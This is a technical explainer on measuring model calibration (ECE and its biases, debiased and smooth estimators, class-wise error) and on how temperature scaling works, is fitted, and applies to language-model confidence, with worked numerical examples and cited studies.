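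Equal-width bins have a further problem when confidence is usually high. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) notes that most of modern models' answers fall in the last few bins. Those bins then carry nearly all the weight, so ECE depends almost entirely on a few broad averages, even when it is computed with 15 bins.

More bins would seem to be the answer, but each bin then has fewer answers in it.

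### How much twenty answers can show

Suppose an agent gives 20 answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 16 right. Its observed accuracy equals its confidence, but the standard error of that accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09, and the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. The same 16 right answers would also have been compatible with perfect calibration if the agent's confidence had been 0.6 or 0.9.

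Narrowing the interval to about ±0.05 takes about 250 answers in the bin, or 2,500 across ten bins of equal size. Narrowing it to ±0.02 takes more than 1,500 per bin. The uncertainty is greatest when accuracy is near one half and smaller when it is near 0 or 1.

These chance gaps don't average out over many bins, because ECE takes the absolute value of each one. If a perfectly calibrated agent gives 20 answers at 0.8 confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 0.8 by 0.07 on average. Its ECE should be zero, but the measured value will be higher about 78 percent of the time.

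The same calculation shows that the twenty-answer example is weak evidence. An agent whose real chances of being right were exactly 0.9 and 0.6 would have an average ECE of 0.095 on ten answers at each confidence level, so the original agent's ECE of 0.10 is about what a perfectly calibrated agent would get. Its AUROC is no more informative, since seven right out of ten is hardly different from six.

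Roelofs, Cain and colleagues studied this bias with simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They modelled the confidence of a real image classifier, generated outcomes as if the classifier were perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE with 15 equal-width bins on samples of 200. Over a million repetitions, ECE was systematically large even though the true calibration error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so ECE is least trustworthy for checking whether a correction has fully worked.

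Binning therefore biases ECE downward through cancellation inside wide bins and upward through chance variation in sparse ones. The balance depends on the number of bins, so that choice can change a study's result. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared image classifiers of one family after temperature scaling, and the more accurate models had lower ECE with one number of bins but higher ECE with another. The upward bias is smaller for more accurate models, so adding bins makes them look better by comparison.

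### Better estimates

One simple improvement is to sort the answers by confidence and divide them into equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers. No bin is then nearly empty, and confidence ranges with many answers get more bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. They also proposed choosing the number of bins by adding more for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. This assumes that a sensible model's accuracy does not fall as its confidence rises.

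They then used both measures to choose among three methods of correcting confidence, including temperature scaling, for each of ten image classifiers. Using the usual ECE led to the same choice as using their best estimate of the true error for three classifiers, and using their version did so for seven.

A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the gap that chance would produce anyway. Kumar and colleagues take theirs from meteorology. It works with squared gaps, and for each bin it uses

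(accᵢ − confᵢ)² − accᵢ(1 − accᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1)

For the ten answers at 0.9 this is 0.04 − 0.21/9 = 0.017, and for the ten at 0.6 it is 0 − 0.24/9 = −0.027. The average is −0.005. The true squared error cannot be negative, so this estimate means that the twenty answers show no sign of miscalibration beyond chance. Kumar and colleagues prove that this estimator also needs less data, because the number of answers required grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the number of bins.

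Berta and colleagues avoid bins by defining calibration error as the improvement in a proper score that the best possible correction would bring. In the table above, the best correction lowers the original agent's Brier score from 0.245 to 0.225, and the difference of 0.02 is Murphy's miscalibration term. To estimate the improvement, they fit a correction on four fifths of the answers and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth is tested once. A correction that has only fitted noise will do badly on the held-out answers, so the estimate tends to be too low, whereas ordinary ECE tends to be too high. They extend the method from squared gaps to the absolute gaps that ECE uses by changing the score.

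The paper tested 17 estimators on the predictions of real two-class models, with outcomes generated so that the true error was known. Most estimators that used the same answers for fitting and measuring overestimated the absolute gap in 69 to 98 percent of trials. The versions of the paper's own method overestimated it in 13 to 34 percent. However, the default version was statistically tied with the simplest repair, ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins, so its practical advantage was small. The models used tabular data and most were already well calibrated, so the ranking may not carry over to badly overconfident language models.

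### Distance from calibration

Even with a larger sample, ECE is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in confidence can make it jump. For example, the constant agent says 0.65 every time and has an ECE of 0. Suppose it raises its confidence to 0.651 on the ten questions where it gets seven right, and lowers it to 0.649 on the ten where it gets six right. If a bin boundary lies at 0.65, as it does with twenty equal-width bins, the agent now has two bins with gaps of 0.049 each. Its ECE rises to 0.049 after a change of only 0.001 in its confidence, even though the agent has become more useful, with its AUROC rising from 0.5 to 0.555.

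In *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022), Błasiok and colleagues start from a different idea, the smallest change that would make the agent calibrated. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) writes it as

distance from calibration = the minimum over all perfectly calibrated g of the average of |f(x) − g(x)|

where f(x) is the agent's confidence on question x and g(x) is the confidence of a calibrated alternative. (Strictly, it is an infimum, which the distance may approach without reaching.) The agent that says 0.651 and 0.649 is 0.001 away from one that always says 0.65, so its distance from calibration is at most 0.001. Small changes in confidence always produce small changes in this distance. It is also never larger than ECE computed without bins, as *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction* (2024)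 proves, because replacing each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence is one way of reaching calibration, and its cost is exactly the ECE.

Researchers cannot search through all calibrated alternatives, so they use the smooth calibration error instead. It is the largest average of w(confidence) × (outcome − confidence) over all bounded functions w that never change by more than the confidence does. Because w must be nearly the same at 0.651 and 0.649, the two gaps of 0.049 almost cancel, and the error is less than 0.0001. The 2022 paper proves that this error stays within fixed bounds of the true distance.

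SmoothECE, a related measure with a similar name, replaces bins with a sliding weighted average, in which answers count for more the closer their confidence is to the level in question. The user still has to choose the width of the average or let the software choose it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, fixed the width at 0.05 to keep its results comparable with bins of that size. In *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues kept the bins but let each answer belong partly to several, because they wanted to train networks directly on calibration error, which hard bin edges prevent.

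The distance is more stable than ECE, but it also measures only calibration, which limits it as a measure of self-knowledge. Like ECE, it is zero for the agent that always says 0.65.

### The options an agent did not choose

All the measures so far use the agent's confidence in its own answer and ignore the probabilities of the other options. This is enough for the self-belief "my answer is right", but not for a belief function over possible selves. Suppose that in each of 100 cases the belief function gives the artist a probability of 0.67, the teacher 0.24 and the engineer 0.09. The true self is the artist 67 times, the teacher 9 times and the engineer 24 times. ECE is zero, yet the probabilities of the teacher and the engineer are both off by 0.15.

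Class-wise calibration error treats each option as a separate yes-or-no question. It compares the probability stated for each option with how often that option was correct, then averages the gaps over the options. In the example this gives (0 + 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.10. Kumar and colleagues define a version with squared gaps, which can give more weight to the options that matter most. They show why this is needed with a diagnosis that assigns 50 percent to a benign tumour and 10 percent to an aggressive cancer. A doctor may act on the 10 percent, so it should be accurate too.

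The choice of measure can change which correction looks best. Vector scaling, an alternative to temperature scaling, uses a separate multiplier for each option. Kumar and colleagues cite other work in which temperature scaling had lower calibration error than vector scaling on the chosen answer, but higher error on the class-wise measure.

Lane describes an even stricter standard, under which all the probabilities in the list must be right together. Among all the cases where the belief function gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the three selves must be true in those proportions. With many options, almost no two lists are alike, so bins are of little use. Berta and colleagues' method doesn't need bins, and in their tests on problems with 3 to 26 options it typically recovered about 72 percent of the true absolute error.

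### Which measure to report

Lane counts 82 measures of calibration. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* observes that scientific publications usually report ECE. Developers of large language models often report no calibration measure at all. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although OpenAI had published some for GPT-4. The paper calls for a calibration score with every benchmark result. Most benchmarks already mark answers right or wrong, so they would need only a confidence figure for each answer. Long free-form answers are harder, because it is often unclear what counts as right or which confidence figure to use.

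Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployed models, because it doesn't show whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. They are correct about that limitation, but the constant agent shows the danger of leaving AUROC out. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports ECE, the Brier score and AUROC together, which seems the better practice. If a report also gives accuracy and the number of answers, a reader can tell whether a poor Brier score comes from miscalibration, weak discrimination or hard questions.

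The figures also need confidence intervals. The usual method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the recorded answers, with replacement, and recomputes the measure each time. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) used 1,000 bootstrap samples for SmoothECE and also checked its results with both equal-width and equal-mass bins. The bootstrap estimates how much a measure varies from sample to sample but does not remove ECE's upward bias, so a narrow interval can still lie entirely above the true error.

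Comparing ECE between models takes more care because ECE also depends on accuracy. If two models always state a confidence of 1.0, one with 90 percent accuracy has an ECE of 0.10 and one with 60 percent accuracy has an ECE of 0.40. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that many reports of better calibration in larger models reflect this effect. They compared pairs of models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, which typically kept 78 percent of the questions. The model with the better ECE or Brier score on the full set often scored worse on the matched set.

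The matched comparison is useful for testing whether a larger model is better at judging itself, but it has a narrower use than ECE. On questions that both models got wrong, accuracy is zero and any confidence above zero counts as an error, so even a perfectly calibrated model looks overconfident. A user who only needs to know whether a model is right 90% of the time when it reports 0.9 confidence should still look at the full set of questions.

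Small differences in ECE may also matter less than they seem to. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared two image classifiers that could pass difficult pictures to someone else for a fixed penalty. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate classifier had a lower total penalty unless they passed on more than 70 percent of the pictures.

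## How temperature scaling works and how the temperature is fitted

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by the same positive number, T, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

probability of option k = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the options. At T = 1, the model's original probabilities are unchanged. Raising T lowers confidence by shrinking the gaps between the logits, and lowering T does the opposite. A developer can therefore correct a finished model's confidence without retraining it.

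The name comes from statistical physics, where the same formula gives the probability that a system is in each of its states, with a state's energy in place of the negative logit. At low temperature the system is nearly always in its lowest-energy state, and as the temperature rises the probability spreads over more states. In Lee's belief function, the distance between a self and I(m) takes the place of the energy.

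### The same correction without logits

Someone who sees only a model's probabilities can still apply a temperature. The recipe is to raise each probability to the power 1/T and divide by the total:

probability of option k = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

For T = 2, the power is one half, so each probability is replaced by its square root. The table shows this for the question about Australia's capital.

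| Option | Probability at T = 1 | Square root | Probability at T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.816 | 0.506 |
| Sydney | 0.245 | 0.495 | 0.307 |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.186 |

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain why the two methods always give the same result. The logarithm of an option's probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every option, and subtracting the same constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax.

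### What a temperature does to degrees of belief

As T grows without limit, all the scaled logits approach zero and the probability of each of the K options approaches 1/K. As T shrinks towards zero, the probability of the top option approaches 1, or is split equally among the top options if there is a tie.

Between these extremes, raising T always increases uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. For the Australia question, the entropy is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, compared with a maximum of 1.10 for three options.

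The proof is short if one works with β = 1/T. Mattei and Loureiro show that entropy changes with β at the rate

−β × (variance of the logits)

where each logit counts in proportion to its probability. A variance is never negative, so entropy can only fall as β rises, which means it can only rise with T. Other reasonable measures of uncertainty behave the same way. Raising T also lowers the top probability, for example, and never raises the combined probability of the top two options.

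### Why divide by a single number

Instead of dividing by T, a developer could make a model less confident by moving every probability part of the way towards 1/K, or by correcting each option separately. Mattei and Loureiro give two results that distinguish temperature scaling from these alternatives.

Suppose a developer wants the entropy of the Australia probabilities to be 1.02 instead of 0.83. Many lists of three probabilities have that entropy. The one that T = 2 produces is the closest to the original list p, where the distance to a new list q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ q ln(q/p). Its distance is 0.067, compared with 0.070 for the list with the same entropy made by moving each probability about 45 percent of the way to one third. The theorem requires a single top option and no option with zero probability. Under those conditions, temperature scaling is the smallest change,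 by this measure, that adds a required amount of doubt to the probabilities for one question. The theorem doesn't determine how much doubt a question needs or justify using the same T for every question.

The other result concerns linear rescaling, in which each new logit is a weighted sum of the old logits plus a constant. A linear rescaling that never changes the chosen answer, whatever the logits, has the same effect as temperature scaling. The proof uses ties. When all the old logits are zero, all options are tied, so the new logits must be tied too. The added constants are therefore equal and cancel in the softmax. Similar tests with other ties show that each option's logit must affect all the other options' new logits equally, and this shared effect also cancels. The only remaining effect is to multiply all the logits by one positive number, as temperature scaling does.

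A more flexible correction must therefore be nonlinear or risk changing some answers. But the theorem covers all possible lists of logits, and a linear correction may change very few answers on the questions a model actually receives.

### Sampling temperature

Language models use the same formula to generate text. The software divides the model's logits for the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) by a sampling temperature, converts the results to probabilities, and draws a token at random according to them. Developers and users set the sampling temperature by hand to make the text more or less varied, rather than fitting it to a record of right and wrong answers.

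A sampling temperature also changes which answers the model gives. With the probabilities above, an agent sampling at a temperature of 2 would answer "Canberra" only 51 percent of the time. If the agent instead used T = 2 to correct its confidence, it would answer "Canberra" every time and report a confidence of 0.51.

Raising the temperature does not even always make text more varied, because the software applies the temperature to each token separately and not to the text as a whole. Mattei and Loureiro construct a tiny model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second token is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is nearly always 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the first token more likely to be 0, in which case the second hardly varies. The entropy of the two-token text therefore falls slightly, from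 1.077 to 1.067.

### Fitting T to a record

To fit T, a developer needs a calibration set of labelled examples that the model did not see in training. A large network gets nearly all of its training examples right, so its high confidence looks justified on them, and a T fitted to them would be misleading. For CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues trained on 45,000 images, fitted T on 5,000 others and measured the result on another 10,000.

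The developer runs the model once over the calibration set and records the logits and the right answers. The fitted T is the value that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), computed here from the probability the model assigns to the right option. The search is fast because T is a single number. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps and a fraction of a second.

The search also has no false bottoms to get stuck in. Mattei and Loureiro prove that NLL is a convex function of β, so its curve has the shape of a bowl. At the bottom of the bowl, the following condition holds:

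average logit of the right options = average logit expected under the model's probabilities

Statisticians call this moment matching. It also means the model's NLL equals its average entropy, which is the NLL it would get if its probabilities were correct. An overconfident model typically has an NLL well above its entropy, and raising T brings the two together.

One mistake in the calibration set is enough to give the curve a single lowest point, according to Mattei and Loureiro. (That point can be at a negative β if the model's logits tend to favour the wrong options. T must be positive, so the best choice is then to make it as large as possible.)

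If the agent makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the fit fails. Lowering T always raises the probability of the right answers, so NLL keeps falling as T approaches zero and the fitted model becomes completely certain. Complete certainty would be correct for a model that never makes mistakes, but it is more likely that the calibration set was too small to include one. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time has a 12 percent chance of answering 20 out of 20 questions correctly.

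A simple safeguard is to require T to be at least 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence, but this leaves an underconfident model uncorrected. Another is to smooth the labels. In John Platt's 1999 version, when all 20 answers are right, each counts as 21/22 right. If the agent chose between two options with a confidence of 0.9 every time, the fitted T is 0.72 and its confidence becomes 0.955 instead of 1.

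### The twenty answers again

The agent gave ten of its twenty answers with confidence 0.9 and got seven right. It gave the other ten with confidence 0.6 and got six right. If each question had two options, the gap between the two logits is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the more confident answers and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for the others. The table shows the effect of four temperatures.

| T | Confidence where 7 of 10 are right | Confidence where 6 of 10 are right | NLL | ECE |
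| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.719 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.648 | 0.050 |
| 2.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.646 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.647 | 0.045 |

NLL is lowest at T = 2.44. Correcting with this temperature raises the agent's average entropy from 0.50 to 0.646 and lowers its NLL from 0.72 to the same value. ECE falls by about two thirds but does not reach zero, because the correction makes the answers at 0.6 underconfident.

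The fit favours the more confident answers because moment matching weights each mismatch by the gap between the logits. At T = 2.44 the weighted mismatches cancel:

2.20 × (0.70 − 0.711) + 0.41 × (0.60 − 0.541) ≈ 0

A mismatch among the confident answers therefore counts more than five times as much, so the T with the lowest NLL need not have the lowest ECE. In this example, T = 2.59 would lower ECE to 0.030. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) points out that minimising NLL does not even guarantee an improvement in calibration. For example, suppose an agent gives 900 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 540 are right, and 100 answers with confidence 0.999, of which 95 are right. Its ECE is 0.005. The five confident mistakes add so much to the NLL that the fitted T is 1.89, which lowers the confidence of the 900 well-calibrated answers to 0.55 and raises ECE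 to 0.044.

One alternative is to choose the T at which average confidence equals accuracy. Clarté and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name expectation consistency, and Mattei and Loureiro describe it as competitive with minimising NLL. For the twenty answers, this method gives a T of almost exactly 2. Average confidence is then 0.65, which matches accuracy, but ECE is 0.050 because confidence is too high in one group and too low in the other.

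Twenty answers are too few to determine T. The standard error of β, which is 1/T, is about 0.31, so a 95 percent interval around the fitted β of 0.41 runs from −0.2 to just over 1. This interval includes β = 1, which corresponds to the original T of 1. With 2,000 answers in the same proportions, the interval for T would run from about 2.1 to 2.9.

The statistician D. R. Cox used the same calculation in 1958 to test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts, which may be the earliest use of temperature scaling. Cox fitted β and checked whether it differed from 1. A β below 1 means the forecasts vary too much, as the agent's do, and a β above 1 means they "do not vary enough". Medical researchers still use versions of this test. But a forecaster can pass it without being calibrated. Fitting a second temperature to the corrected confidences for the twenty answers would give exactly 1, even though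 the agent now states 0.54 where it is right 60 percent of the time.

### Fitting Lee's belief function

*Emergence of Self-Identity in Artificial Intelligence* does not give a rule for fitting the temperature, but we can fit it by minimising NLL. Because the logits are negative distances, moment matching requires the average distance between the perceived self and the true self to equal the average distance that the belief function predicts.

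Suppose someone collects a hundred cases in which I(m) is the artist and the true self is known. The teacher is at distance 1, the engineer is at distance 2, and all three selves have equal weights. The true self is the artist in 60 cases, the teacher in 30 and the engineer in 10, so the observed average distance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. At T = 1 the belief function predicts an average of 0.42, so it is slightly too confident. At T = 1.20 it predicts 0.5, with degrees of belief of 0.62 for the artist, 0.27 for the teacher and 0.12 for the engineer.

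These numbers are close to the true shares because mistakes become rarer with distance at roughly the rate in the formula. Suppose I(m) is still right in 60 cases, but the true self is the teacher in all of the other 40. The fitted T is then 0.94 and the belief in the artist is 0.68. If the true self is the engineer in all 40, T is 3.28 and the belief is only 0.44. Accuracy is 60 percent each time, but the fitted confidence depends on how far away the designer placed the selves that I(m) missed. Expectation consistency avoids this problem for the top belief by giving T = 1.28 and a belief of 0.60 in all three cases, but the probabilities of the teacher and the engineer can still be badly wrong.

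### The floor under confidence

With K options, the probability of the top option can't fall below 1/K at any temperature. If only 15 percent of an agent's answers to four-option questions are right, as can happen when the questions concern popular misconceptions, its confidence is still at least 0.25, so it is overconfident at every temperature. The floor matters a lot with two or three options but little with a thousand.

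An agent that does worse than 1/K needs an offset as well as a temperature. Platt scaling, which Platt designed for an older kind of classifier called a support vector machine, provides one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Here z is the logit of a yes-or-no claim, and a and b are numbers fitted to the calibration set. a replaces 1/T, and b shifts all the logits up or down. Suppose an agent gives the claim "my answer is right" a confidence of 0.9 every time but is right only 30 percent of the time. With a = 1, an offset of b = −3.04 lowers its confidence to 0.30. If the questions have only two options, the agent should also switch to the opposite answer.

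In Lee's function, the weights of the selves act as offsets, since multiplying by a weight is the same as adding its logarithm to the logit. Fitting the weights along with T would therefore remove the floor.

### Ranking across questions

Temperature scaling never changes which option ranks first within a question, but it can affect discrimination by changing which of two questions the agent is more confident about.

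With two options per question, temperature scaling cannot change which of two questions an agent is more confident about. Confidence then depends only on the gap between the two logits divided by T, so the question with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With three options, confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided, so the order can change. Suppose that at T = 1 an agent gives the options in one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those in another 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, its confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.51 on the first question and from 0.48 to 0.63 on the second, which reverses the order. Confidence rises less on the first question because its top two options are almost equally probable.

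Temperatures above 1 can also change which of two inputs gets the higher confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for the other. The first input has higher confidence at T = 1 (0.58 versus 0.51) but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.41 versus 0.43). According to the paper, such swaps are likely to help only a tiny share of inputs. A better T will therefore rarely make an agent much better at picking out its own mistakes.

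*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) deliberately uses temperature to change how a model's answers rank by confidence. It chooses the T that minimises the error rate among the answers left after the model discards its least confident ones, averaged over different discard rates. This improves the ranking but may not improve calibration. It has no effect on rankings by the top logit or by the gap between the top two logits, because dividing by T preserves the order of both.

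For yes-or-no decisions, temperature scaling does not change how cases rank by confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators, using 20 random splits of the data into fitting and evaluation sets. A single temperature reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It did not change the rates of false alarms and missed violations, or the models' ability to identify the cases that a human should review.

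### More flexible corrections

A correction with more parameters can fix errors that a single T can't. Vector scaling multiplies each option's logit by a separate number and adds a separate offset. Matrix scaling makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. This could correct a model that overrates Sydney only when Canberra is also likely. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) introduced Dirichlet calibration, which applies matrix scaling to the logarithms of the probabilities and penalizes large parameters.

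| Correction | Parameters for K options | With 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

A correction with 10,100 parameters can easily fit noise in 5,000 calibration examples. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) compares matrix scaling to adding another layer to the network, which carries the same risk of overfitting.

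Isotonic regression replaces each probability with a value from a step function that never decreases, and chooses the steps to minimise squared error on the calibration set. For the twenty answers, it would replace 0.9 with 0.7 and leave 0.6 unchanged, which removes all the calibration error. It can also correct a model that is overconfident at some levels and underconfident at others. But with few examples, its steps follow chance variation, and it may give an option a probability of zero, which makes NLL infinite if that option is right.

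### The 2017 experiments

Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by comparing it with these methods, except Dirichlet calibration, which came later. They tested image classifiers on six image datasets and text classifiers on news articles and film reviews, with 19 combinations of dataset and network in total. The table gives ECE with 15 bins for some of these combinations.

| Data | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Matrix | Isotonic |
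| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | ResNet, 110 layers | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.255 | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | LeNet, 5 layers | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.132 | 0.024 |
| Birds, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.211 | 0.052 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.055 | 0.019 | did not converge | 0.048 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Text network, 3 layers | 0.080 | 0.041 | 0.091 | 0.055 |

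Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations. The exception was a collection of Reuters articles, where ECE was already below 0.01 and rose slightly. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any method in 10 of the 15 picture combinations and in none of the four text ones, though it was often close behind the best method. The picture results are more mixed than the paper's claim that temperature scaling did better on them than every other method.

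Temperature scaling had a clearer advantage in accuracy, because it left every answer unchanged. On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling raised the 110-layer ResNet's error rate from 28 to 39 percent. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, raised the ImageNet network's error rate from 22 to 48 percent. Isotonic regression raised it only to 23 percent.

Vector scaling usually did about as well as temperature scaling and barely changed the error rates. Guo and colleagues found that its fitted multipliers were nearly equal, so it in effect applied a single temperature. They concluded that the miscalibration of these networks was simple enough for one number to correct most of it.

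### Later results

The networks of 2017 were overconfident, but newer ones often are not. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* examined 180 image models from 16 families and fitted T on a fifth of ImageNet's validation images. The newest families were more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, and they were still better calibrated after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling removes a model's average overconfidence or underconfidence, so the remaining differences between families must have other causes. For one small model, increasing the number of pretraining images from 1.3 million to 300 million left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185.

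In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three recent image model designs were underconfident on ImageNet rather than overconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2 percent of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. The ECE of the Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate model, fell only from 0.038 to 0.021. A version of isotonic regression that preserves the chosen answers and a method that fits a smooth curve both did better than temperature scaling for every model tested.

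A temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, so a fit that forbids such temperatures can't make this correction. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) fitted an average T of 0.62 to two networks that classify brain tumours from MRI scans. ECE fell from about 0.07 to below 0.02 in one network and to 0.02 in the other.

*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) presents the most extensive challenge to temperature scaling. It considers an idealised case in which the data for each answer follow a bell curve. If the curves have different widths, the best correction involves the square of the logits, which neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can supply. For practical use, the paper proposes a compromise that first fits a temperature and then adds the parameters of matrix scaling,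 with a penalty that keeps them close to zero when calibration data are scarce.

They tested the method on seven kinds of model and 65 tabular datasets, with three splits of each, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The method lowered NLL by 0.021 on average, compared with 0.015 for their best version of temperature scaling. Matrix scaling without the penalty raised NLL by 0.064. Only the new method beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Temperature scaling was not significantly better than no correction.

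The experiments also revealed a bug in the code that Guo and colleagues had released, which they have since fixed. The code's search for T did not always reach the minimum, and it made NLL worse by 0.028 on average. Two implementations of temperature scaling can therefore give different results, even though the problem has only one solution.

The extra parameters helped large image networks less than small ones. On CIFAR-100, a single temperature lowered the NLL of the 110-layer ResNet by 0.602, and the new method lowered it by 0.608. For the small LeNet, the reductions were 0.134 and 0.273, so a single temperature achieved only about half of the new method's improvement. Mattei and Loureiro consider it an open question why such a simple correction works so well. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still recommends temperature scaling as a strong baseline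 that adds almost no overhead. Other researchers keep the division by T but compute a separate temperature for each question.

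## Applying a temperature to a language model's confidence

An image classifier has one logit for each category, so the softmax gives its confidence directly. A language model has one logit for each token in its vocabulary and writes an answer as a string of tokens. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing but have different probabilities, and neither probability is the chance that the answer is right. Before applying a temperature, researchers must therefore choose a number to treat as the model's confidence. They mostly use the probability of an answer letter, the probability of the word "True", the agreement among repeated answers, or a confidence figure that the model writes out.

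### Where the confidence figure comes from

Temperature scaling is easiest to apply to multiple-choice questions. The researcher sets up the prompt so that the next token must be an answer letter, then applies the softmax to the logits of the letters alone. *Safety-Flag* does this for content moderation, where (A) means "flag this" and (B) means "do not flag". Temperature scaling divides the letters' logits by the temperature before the softmax, as it does with the logits of an image classifier's categories.

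Open-ended questions have no answer letters whose probabilities can serve as the model's confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model write an answer, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They used the probability of the token "True", which they call P(True), as a direct measure of the model's belief that its answer is right. Temperature scaling divides the logits of "True" and "False" by T, so a high T pulls P(True) towards 0.5 but never past it. Moving P(True) across 0.5 requires the offset from Platt scaling.

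Confidence can be measured from agreement between answers, without using logits. The researcher asks the same question ten times with some randomness in the sampling, and if eight of the answers are "Canberra", the confidence is 0.8. The researcher can then apply a temperature to the finished shares, so that T = 2 turns 0.8 and 0.2 into 0.67 and 0.33. But ten identical answers give a share of 1, which stays at 1 at any temperature. The researcher can instead divide the token logits by the temperature before the model samples its answers, which changes how varied the answers are. This is the usual sampling temperature, except that the researcher fits it to results.

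Verbalised confidence is a figure such as "95%" that the model writes after its answer. The tokens in "95%" have logits, but those only determine which figure the model writes. To apply a temperature to the figure itself, one has to work backwards to a logit. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, treat a stated confidence s as the probability of "right" in a choice between "right" and "wrong". The logits behind such a pair of probabilities must be ln(s) + b and ln(1 − s) + b, for some unknown constant b. The constant cancels in the softmax, and the gap between the two logits is ln(s / (1 − s)), known as the log-odds, so the corrected confidence is

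corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−ln(s / (1 − s)) / T))

The table shows the steps for T = 2.

| Stated confidence | Log-odds | Log-odds divided by 2 | Corrected confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 1.47 | 0.81 |
| 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 1.00 |

The last row is a practical problem because language models often output a confidence of 100 percent. Before fitting T, someone has to replace 1.00 with a slightly lower number, and the choice can matter a great deal.

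### Why pretraining favours calibration

In pretraining, a model is trained to predict each next token in a vast amount of text by lowering the NLL of the tokens that follow. NLL is a strictly proper score, so if the letter B follows a certain kind of question 30 percent of the time, the model gets the lowest NLL by giving B a probability of 0.3.

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its internal state by a matrix of weights, so doubling those weights doubles every logit. Training can therefore rescale the logits just as a temperature does. If dividing all the logits by 1.2 lowered the NLL on the training text, training would tend to shrink the weights until such a division no longer helped. A well-trained model should therefore have a fitted temperature close to 1 on text like its training text.

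This argument applies only to the average over all tokens, so overconfidence about chemistry could still cancel underconfidence about geography. It also concerns predicting what people write. After an exam question and the word "Answer:", the next letter in a document is usually the right one, so predicting the text is nearly the same task as predicting the right answer. But where people usually write a popular misconception, a model that matches the text perfectly will give the wrong answer with high confidence.

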